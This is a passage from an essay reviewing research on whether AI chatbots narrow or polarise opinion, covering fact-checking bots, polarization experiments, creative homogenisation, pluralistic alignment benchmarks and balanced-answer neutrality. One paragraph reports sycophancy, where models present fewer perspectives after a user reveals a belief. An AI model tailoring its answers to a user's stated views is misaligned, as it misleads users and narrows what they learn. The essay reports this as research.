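| True headline, correct verdict | +0.93 | +1.09 |
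| False headline, correct verdict | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| True headline, wrong verdict | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| False headline, wrong verdict | +0.45 | +0.27 |

Correct verdicts worked for both liberals and conservatives, and a bot's politics made little difference to how people responded. The main exception was that when a bot confirmed a true headline that was bad for people's own side, their trust in the headline rose less if the bot also seemed politically distant. This effect appeared only in the first study, and not for false headlines.

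Wrong verdicts also changed people's minds. A bot that called a true headline false reduced trust in the headline by about as much as a correct verdict would have raised it. Both bots were right most of the time, so the net effect was good, but a second bot that made the same errors as the first would not have protected people from them.

Although people were willing to listen to both bots, they split along political lines when they had to pick one. The left bot was chosen by 88.8% of liberals, and the right bot by 64.2% of conservatives and about a quarter of moderates. The share choosing the left bot was 53 points higher among liberals than among conservatives, compared with a gap of at most 19.9 points in the experiment with well-known AI systems. The sorting was probably stronger here because the lists of news outlets made the bots' politics obvious. Chatbots that advertised their politics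 could divide the public in a similar way.

In this case, sorting did little harm to people's knowledge because both bots usually judged headlines correctly. The right-leaning bot was slightly less accurate, especially on true headlines, where it was correct 80% to 86% of the time, compared with 88% to 91% for the left-leaning bot. Separate audiences can still learn the same facts if their sources rely on the same independent fact-checkers.

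*Prior beliefs & automated fact checking* found that people's belief in misinformation after an automated correction still depended strongly on their earlier position, and took this as a sign of bias in how they judged the evidence. But the same dependence would appear if the correction moved everyone by the same amount. Tenants and landlords, for example, could both become better informed and remain just as far apart.

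### Warmer feelings and changed opinions

In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (Kim, Seckin and colleagues, 2026), 1,983 Democrats and Republicans discussed an issue they cared about with GPT-4.1. The chatbot played a member of their own party or the other party, and either agreed or disagreed with them. For the comparison group, it played a member of their own party who agreed with them, which is roughly what a congenial chatbot would do.

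Before the conversation, affective polarization averaged 47.5 points on a measure based on how warmly people felt towards the two parties. An opposing-party chatbot that agreed with them reduced it by 5.3 points compared with the congenial chatbot, mainly because people felt warmer towards the other party. A same-party chatbot that disagreed reduced it by 3.1 points, but mainly because people felt colder towards their own party. An opposing-party chatbot that disagreed also seemed to reduce it, by 3.0 points, but this result didn't hold up among people who had correctly understood the chatbot's position.

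These conversations mostly changed how people felt about the parties and how far away they thought each party was on the issue, and none clearly changed people's own positions. After at least a month, the only remaining difference was that people who had talked with a disagreeing member of their own party saw themselves as further from that party on the issue. People also enjoyed a conversation less when it challenged their expectations, so they might not choose one like it again.

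*Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies with 3,960 partisans. In the first, people chose between thinking about their own death and talking about immigration for three minutes with a supporter of the other party, either a real person or a chatbot. On average, they found the conversation with a person about as unpleasant as 9.7 minutes of thinking about death, and the one with a chatbot about as unpleasant as 5.1 minutes. A chatbot may therefore reach people who would refuse to talk with a real opponent.

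In another study, 500 people talked for ten minutes about the environment with a chatbot playing a typical member of the other party. Their feelings towards that party warmed by 4.3 points out of 100, and they became better at estimating its members' views. The chatbots' portrayals weren't accurate. The one playing a Republican scored 3.08 out of 5 for environmental concern, compared with 3.73 for real Republicans. But Democrats had thought Republicans were even less concerned, so the chatbot still made their estimates more accurate. The same exaggeration could have misled people who already knew the other party's views well.

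This study had no control group, but a later one with 679 Democrats did. Those who had talked with the Republican chatbot rated Republicans at 29 out of 100, compared with 17 for those who had debated cats and dogs with a chatbot or played a video game. In a further experiment, 67% of people who had talked with an opposing chatbot chose a real conversation with an opponent over thinking about death, compared with 61% of the control group. In the final study, most of the added warmth was gone within a week.

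In *Reducing political polarization through conversations with artificial intelligence*, Hruschka and Appel (2026) report two experiments with 1,035 Americans. Chatbots argued against some participants' most polarized views on topics such as gun regulation and aid to Ukraine. These participants ended up with less extreme views than those who discussed something nonpolitical. A firm, direct style was enough to produce this effect, but people felt warmer towards opponents and more readily admitted the limits of their knowledge when the chatbot also accepted other positions and asked questions.

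Participants' initial views may explain the difference from Kim, Seckin and colleagues' result, because people with extreme views have more room to become moderate. The chatbots' tasks may also explain it. Hruschka and Appel's chatbots were assigned to argue against a view, while Kim, Seckin and colleagues' chatbots spoke for a party and a position in a short, civil exchange.

People can come to dislike their opponents less without the range of opinions narrowing. A landlord, for example, may feel less hostile to tenants' campaigners but still oppose rent caps. The range does narrow if everyone's views become less extreme. That may be welcome where the extreme views rested on mistakes, but it is a loss if some were well-founded minority positions. Effects on feelings also seem to fade quickly, as the Fox viewers' new beliefs did once they stopped watching CNN.

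The chatbots in Kim, Seckin and colleagues' experiment all ran on one OpenAI model, which could play either party and argue either side. A single provider could therefore offer every user the other side's case.

### How ideas spread across many users

*Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024) is the best-known early evidence that AI can help each person and still reduce variety across a group. In the study, 293 people wrote very short stories, some alone and others with the option of getting one or up to five opening ideas from GPT-4. Another 600 people rated the stories without knowing who had used AI. Stories by writers with access to five ideas scored 8.1% higher for novelty and 9.0% higher for usefulness than stories by people who wrote alone, and the least creative writers gained the most.

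But the stories with AI help were also more like each other. A story's similarity to the average story in its group was about 0.9 points higher when the writer was offered one AI idea, and 0.7 points higher when the writer was offered five from the same model. Those increases are roughly a tenth of the full range of similarity scores among stories that people wrote alone. Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma, because each writer gains from the help while readers as a group get less variety.

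Later studies have mostly had similar results. *Generative AI and Creativity* (2025) pooled six experiments from four studies, with 1,017 participants, and found that ideas were 0.86 standard deviations less diverse when people worked with AI than when they worked alone. That is a small number of experiments, and the 95% confidence interval is wide (0.40 to 1.33), but even the lower end is a noticeable loss of diversity.

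Who comes up with the idea seems to matter most. In *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026), people's metaphors became significantly more alike when AI supplied the ideas, but not when people supplied them and AI helped in other ways. Groups of writers with more varied language backgrounds produced more varied metaphors, but kept this advantage only if they continued to generate the ideas themselves.

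*AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) also found that when models repeatedly revised their own product ideas, many of the results converged on similar features, such as added scents. One of the more successful ways to get variety was to give the model a problem that a student had identified and ask for a different solution.

A tenant who has her own reasons for supporting a rent cap and asks a chatbot to tidy up her letter will therefore probably add more to the debate than one who asks it what to write. But Sourati and colleagues describe research in which even polishing by models made texts more alike in complexity and left fewer clues to their authors' politics, personality and age.

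### One assistant or two

An experiment from the University of Toronto comes closest to testing whether a second model preserves variety. In *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance*, Kumar, Vincentius and colleagues (2026) had people write one argumentative and one creative essay. Some wrote alone, some with either Claude or ChatGPT, and some with both. The researchers extracted each essay's main points and compared them across writers using the cosine similarity of their vectors.

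| Help available | Average similarity of ideas |
|---|---|
| None | 0.735 |
| Claude or ChatGPT | 0.748 |
| Claude and ChatGPT together | 0.737 |

Essays were better when people had one or two assistants than when they wrote alone. Ideas were significantly more alike with one assistant than with none, but not with two.

The researchers randomly gave each person in the middle row either Claude or ChatGPT and analysed the two groups together. Having two models in the population didn't prevent people's ideas from becoming more alike, but giving each person both models may have. This supports the view that diversity among models protects people mainly when each person uses more than one.

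The evidence is weak, however. The difference between one assistant and two narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.065), and only 247 people produced two usable essays. The two assistants also had different jobs. For the argumentative essay, for example, one raised counterarguments and the other concentrated on logic and evidence, so one model in two roles might have worked just as well. People with two assistants were also more likely to feel overwhelmed or confused, and they found the help less useful.

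Stories and essays are also an imperfect measure of beliefs, because someone can submit a conventional essay and privately hold an unusual opinion. But the experiments with slanted writing assistants suggest that help with writing can change what people think as well as what they write.

### Looking for models' mistakes in human forecasts

If many people adopted AI models' mistakes, those mistakes should appear in human judgments. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) looked for them on Metaculus, a website where people estimate the probability of future events. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 568 questions whose outcomes were already known. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, while the correlation between human forecasters' errors is typically 0.1 to 0.3. At a correlation of 0.77, the three models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones.

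Spiro then took 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. The community's forecasts did move towards the models' answers. But the models' answers were often closer to the truth, and forecasters would have moved that way anyway as they learned more. To separate the two influences, Spiro used the equation

change in forecast = β₀ + β₁ × (outcome − old forecast) + β₂ × (models' answer − old forecast)

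Here β₁ measures movement towards the truth and β₂ any further movement towards the models. The estimate for β₂ was 0.023 (95% confidence interval −0.027 to 0.073), so the forecast moved an estimated 2.3% of the distance to the models' answer, but the true figure could be zero or about three times as high. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the estimated size.

This is not very reassuring for two other reasons. The later forecasts began in February 2023, when ChatGPT had been available for about two months and the models used for comparison didn't exist yet. The forecasters also had little reason to copy a chatbot, since they were more accurate. Their average squared error was 0.084, compared with 0.161 for the best of the three models.

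Spiro found no fall in the variance of the community's forecasts either, but each forecast is a weighted median of many people's estimates, so individual forecasters could have become more alike without changing the median. A comparison of errors by subject suggests that people made similar mistakes before ChatGPT existed, which would fit the idea that models learned some of their biases from people. But the comparison covers only five subjects, too few to settle this.

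### The missing experiment

No one seems to have run the experiment that would answer the main question most directly. Researchers would randomly assign people to use one shared model, one of several models, a model that fits their politics, or several models together. After some months, they would measure how far people's beliefs differed within each political camp and between camps. They would also need a group that used no chatbot, a test of factual knowledge, and a test of whether people could explain the other side's reasons.

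Existing studies each cover part of the question. Velez and colleagues observed people for months but didn't compare one model with several. Hewitt and colleagues assigned different models and measured the spread of opinion, but after only one conversation. Kumar and colleagues compared one assistant with two, but only in short essays. He and colleagues let people choose a congenial bot, but tested its effect only on trust in eight headlines.

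The rent example gives a rough idea of how large the experiment would have to be. Suppose people move 30% of the way towards a chatbot's answer, and researchers compare only the final spread of opinion. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the 5% significance level, they would need about 70 people per group to distinguish complete sorting from a single shared chatbot, and about 3,100 per group to distinguish two randomly assigned chatbots from a single shared one.

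If people move only 6% of the way, closer to the effect of the eight-week hidden campaign, these numbers rise to about 3,200 and more than 5 million. Measuring opinions beforehand would reduce both numbers, but even then an experiment of realistic size could probably detect the effect of sorting but not the effect of random variety among models.

Individual assignment would also miss what happens when people talk to each other. Someone assigned one chatbot may repeat its arguments to neighbours assigned another, which would reduce the differences between the groups. Researchers could avoid some of this by assigning whole towns or workplaces to the same chatbot, but they would then need many more people. They would also have to persuade people to give up their usual chatbot for months, while providers kept changing the models.

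## Attempts to bring several viewpoints to one user

Even if providers offered chatbots with very different politics, most users would still regularly use only one. A tenant who asks only ChatGPT about rent caps is not affected by what Claude or Grok would have answered. Some researchers and companies have therefore tried to show each user several viewpoints.

Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, distinguish three goals, using the question of whether a city should expand its car-free streets. A model can set out the main positions people hold, argue from whichever position the user requests, or vary its answers so that their mix matches public opinion. Only the first approach reliably shows each user more than one position. A model that argues from a requested position would give users only their own side if they asked for it, and even a model that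 matched public opinion perfectly would still give each user a single answer, picked by chance.

### One answer that covers the range

When one answer presents several viewpoints, researchers call it Overton pluralism, after the Overton window. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) defines the window as the set of all reasonable answers to a question, and a fully pluralistic answer covers them all.

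The easiest method is to ask the model for several views, but *Modular Pluralism* (2024) found that this often produced a rigid template beginning "On one hand". It instead used several smaller models, each trained on text from a different community, to comment on the question, and a larger model to summarize their comments. This improved coverage of different values by up to 50.3%. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trained single models to cover several views. In one test, a small Qwen model's average score rose from 23.2 with prompting to 41.3 with training. But automatic scores like these can't show whether people who hold a view would recognize it in the answer.

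Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, asked people directly, which makes theirs probably the best recent benchmark. They recruited 1,208 Americans and gave each person three of 60 questions. Participants wrote down their own view, rated how well eight models' answers represented it, and voted on other participants' statements. The researchers used the votes to sort people into groups with similar views. A model covered a group's view if the group's average rating was at least 4 out of 5. Then

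coverage = number of views the answer covers / number of views people hold

For example, participants held six views on gun control. An answer that represented only people who wanted stricter laws (61% of participants) and people with one kind of mixed position (5%) would score 2/6, or 0.33. If each view were weighted by the number of people who held it, the answer would score about 0.66.

The eight models averaged 0.39. A model that covered only one view on each question would have scored 0.17. On the weighted measure they averaged 0.48, less than the 0.52 a model would get by satisfying only the largest group on each question. Large groups may have been hard to satisfy because people who share a view don't always agree on whether an answer represents it. The threshold is also strict, since an answer can mention a view without its holders feeling mostly represented. The models, which included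 GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are now old. Their ranking also depended heavily on the questions: OpenAI's o4-mini did best on the 15 political questions but worst on the weighted measure for the other 45.

This measure doesn't account for the reader's time, since a longer answer can always cover more. Six positions on rent caps, with reasons for each, may be more than a tenant wants to read. Wu and Bodhwani also warn that a model can seem more pluralistic by adding positions that nobody holds. Rare views that people do hold are still the most likely to be left out. *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (2026) compared reviews by models and people, and found that some models covered nearly the full range of perspectives but gave the rarer ones too little space.

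Sycophancy can also narrow the range of viewpoints a user sees. In *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions*, Mundada, Surana and colleagues (2026) compared models' answers with the claims people made in open discussions. They found that models covered fewer perspectives once the user had revealed a belief. A landlord who begins by complaining about rent caps may get a narrower answer than one who asks what people think of the caps.

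### Giving people different answers to choose from

Preference training could teach models to offer more views, but only if the rated answers contain those views. Suppose a user writes, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would like a reply that draws on their faith, and others would prefer a secular one. If the model writes four secular replies, the ratings can't show that anyone wanted a religious one. Pooling feedback from the whole public can stop models from diverging, but it wouldn't solve this problem.

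*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) measured how far models' answers fall short of what people want. The study surveyed nationally representative samples totaling 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday requests, such as for travel recommendations or help with writing, and chose among four replies to each. One was a model's ordinary reply, one was balanced, and two reflected opposite values. Most requests tested one of two contrasts that researchers use to compare values around the world: traditional and religious against secular, and economic and physical security against self-expression.

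In every country, people's choices varied widely around the balanced position. Twenty-one models then answered the same requests freely. In English, nearly all the models' scores were on the side of secular values and self-expression, compared with only 41% of people's scores. The lean was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and some models moved towards traditional and security values in Hindi.

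The comparison probably exaggerates human variety somewhat. Each person made only about seven choices on each contrast, so even people who chose at random would have got noticeably different scores, while each model's score was an average over all the relevant requests. But this noise can't explain why 21 models from different developers all leaned the same way.

Zhang and colleagues' remedy is negatively correlated sampling, which makes a reply less likely if a similar one is already in the set. They had the model write four replies together, instead of separately as is usual, by telling it to "Generate four responses that represent diverse values." The share of sets with at least one traditional reply rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with at least one reply favouring security rose from 30% to 53%. Raising the temperature had no such consistent effect.

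In training experiments, one model sampled in this way was more useful for learning people's varied preferences than 21 models sampled in the usual way. So how a provider samples answers can matter more than how many models it uses. The team used the method to build the Community Alignment dataset, which contains 233,319 comparisons by people in the same five countries. The dataset has no political requests, so it can't show whether the method would produce a better range of answers about rent caps.

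### Several voices side by side

Some products keep the viewpoints apart instead of blending them. *Perplexity Launches “Model Council” to Cross-Validate AI Answers Across Top Models* describes a feature for subscribers to Perplexity's Max plan. Several leading models answer the same question, and another model writes a combined answer that shows where they agree and differ. CIOL's *Perplexity’s Model Council aims to fix the model choice problem* presents it mainly as a research tool for people who don't know which model to trust with a task, so it is meant to improve reliability more than political variety.

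There is some demand for such tools. In a survey for *LLMartini* (2025), a tool for comparing and combining models' answers, 93% of users said they used two or more models at the same time. But 72% of them used models more than five times a day, so they were not typical of the public.

A single model can also present several viewpoints. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) proposes chatbots that show users several personas at once. It argues that a single polished answer gives readers little reason to compare perspectives or look for gaps. Designers would have to choose how many personas to include, how to label them, and whether to show them all or hide the dissenting ones until the user asks. The paper notes that role-playing games typically use three to six characters.

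Poole-Dayan and colleagues' results suggest how much a panel of different models could add. Coverage rose from 39% to 69% when they counted a view as covered if any of the eight models covered it. That is a large gain, but eight independent models, each covering a random 39% of the views, would together have covered 98% (1 − 0.61⁸). About 2.3 such models would be enough to reach 69%. The actual models evidently missed many of the same views, though some groups may be hard for any answer to satisfy.

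A panel can also share the user's slant. *Single LLM Debate, MoLaCE* (2025) points out that when several agents debate a slanted question, they all start from the same slant, like several sources inside one echo chamber. If the landlord asks why rent caps always fail, all five agents may give him reasons without questioning whether rent caps do always fail.

Agreement among the voices could make the user too confident. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* cites an experiment in which groups of AI agents shifted people's opinions on topics such as self-driving cars, and larger groups had more influence. It warns that a panel with too little real diversity could increase the pressure to conform, and that a company could use the appearance of variety to steer people towards one conclusion.

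The best evidence for presenting opposing views comes from questions of fact. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19 after either a debate between two AI systems or advice from one. The debate made their judgments more accurate and their confidence better matched to their accuracy, even when they had held strong beliefs beforehand. Because these claims were factual, the result may not extend to questions of value. It may apply to the effects of a rent cap, for example, but not to whether the cap is fair.

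Showing users several answers doesn't seem to damage trust much. *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity* (2025) found no significant effect on how trustworthy or reliable people thought a system was. Some participants checked the answers for consistency, which is sensible but can mislead when all the answers come from one model, because they can share the same errors.

The main drawback of showing users several viewpoints is the attention it takes. In the Toronto writing experiment, people with two assistants were more likely to feel overwhelmed than people with one. A combined answer like Perplexity's saves reading, but it relies on one model to select the disagreements that matter. There is also very little evidence about how people use panels over weeks or months. They may read every viewpoint at first and later only the one they like.

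### One answer that both sides approve of

A third design tries to write a single answer that opponents will both accept. Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, treat this as a definition of neutrality. They first rule out any answer if another does better with one side and no worse with the other. Among the rest, they choose the one with the smallest gap:

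gap = |approval on one side − approval on the other|

Ruling out inferior answers matters, because an answer that both sides disliked equally would have no gap at all.

The study covered 20 American controversies over values, such as abortion and gun control. For each one, the researchers took ten questions, ranging from neutral to strongly slanted, from Reddit posts, which made 200 prompts. Five models answered each prompt as they ordinarily would. GPT 5.4 also wrote one answer for each side and a balanced answer. The balanced answer had a short paragraph for each side and a closing sentence about trade-offs. In total, there were 1,600 responses.

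The 7,434 participants each stated their position on four issues and rated one answer on each, without knowing which model wrote it. They rated their agreement with the statement "I approve of this AI response" from 0 (strongly disagree) to 1 (strongly agree). The table gives the average ratings for people on the more conservative and more liberal sides of each issue.

| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side |
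|---|---|---|
| GPT, arguing the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT, arguing the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Claude, ordinary | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Gemini, ordinary | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Llama, ordinary | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| GPT, ordinary | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Grok, ordinary | 0.60 | 0.61 |

By the study's definition, the balanced answer was best on 12 of the 20 issues. Compared with GPT's ordinary answer, it scored 0.08 higher among conservatives and 0.03 lower among liberals. Grok's ordinary answers had almost no gap between the two sides on average, but the balanced answer did better with both. Grok's lean also varied by issue, for example towards liberals on abortion and towards conservatives on deportation.

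People still preferred answers that took their own side, whereas Andrew Hall reported that people preferred neutral answers even to ones that matched their party. But people on each side rated the balanced answer only 0.06 points lower, and they rated it almost as fair as one that agreed with them. The drop was much larger on some issues, reaching 26% for conservatives on abortion and 14% for liberals on cutting police budgets, apparently because people objected to seeing the other side at all. One participant replied to a balanced answer on school vouchers that there "are not two sides of this coin".

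These ratings show that balanced answers needn't drive partisans away, but they don't show that anyone learned from them. Rating one answer in a survey is also easier than regularly using a chatbot that keeps bringing up the other side. And two paragraphs can't cover the six views on gun control that Poole-Dayan and colleagues found. They also reported that models with better coverage tended to seem more politically slanted in Hall's survey, with a correlation of −0.41 between coverage and neutrality. With only seven models, this could easily be chance, but adding a view could plausibly annoy some readers and help others feel represented.

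### False balance

Balanced answers may give equal space to sides that don't deserve it. Suppose most economists think a proposed rent cap would reduce building. An answer that gave each side of this factual question one paragraph could leave a tenant thinking that the experts were evenly divided. If tenants disliked the economists' view, a rule that rewarded equal approval from both sides might also encourage the chatbot to soften that view.

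Stray and colleagues reply that they chose disputes over values, and that most real controversies include one. They also hypothesize that people will mark down misleading arguments from the other side, which would push answers towards accuracy. But in the fact-checking experiment, the left-leaning and right-leaning bots' wrong verdicts changed people's trust in headlines about as much as their correct ones did, so readers may not notice what is misleading. For rent caps, it seems safer to state what the evidence suggests about building and use the equal paragraphs only for how much weight to give tenants and owners.

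Someone also has to decide which positions to include. Stray and colleagues suggest a rule based on group size. A chatbot with room for five positions would have to represent any like-minded group that made up at least a fifth of the public. This would stop a provider from excluding large groups, but it could still leave out a small group with a good argument. Critics of formal equality object that treating unequal sides alike preserves the status quo. Stray and colleagues answer that equal approval gives a minority more weight than its numbers would, and that people often disagree about which side is more powerful.

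### When everyone reads the same balanced answer

Giving everyone the same balanced answer would itself create a monoculture. Stray and colleagues partly accept this, because they prefer one source that everyone trusts to rival sources trusted by hostile groups. But they want several such models, and don't think every AI system has to be neutral. Providers could also follow their rule and still choose different arguments, since the rule is based only on how much each side approves.

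The best reply to the objection is that a balanced answer gives readers the disagreement instead of a verdict. The tenant and the landlord can read the same two paragraphs and still vote differently because they weigh security and ownership differently. But if readers treat the midpoint as the sensible position, a balanced answer has the same effect as one central chatbot in the earlier arithmetic.

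The evidence on this is indirect. Opinions moved closer together in the deliberative polls that Hewitt and colleagues used for comparison, but not after chatbot conversations. Neither result isolates the effect of a balanced answer. The studies of coverage and approval didn't measure whether people's opinions changed.

The evidence about the arguments themselves is better. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* found that the apparent loss of variety after models are trained as assistants comes largely from dropping unhelpful content and from longer answers that each combine several of the base model's shorter ones. Two answers can therefore look alike because both are more comprehensive, which supports the reply. But the eight models in Poole-Dayan and colleagues' benchmark together still missed 31% of the views people held. If balanced answers on rent caps have similar gaps, tenants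 and landlords may keep disagreeing without either side considering some of the positions.
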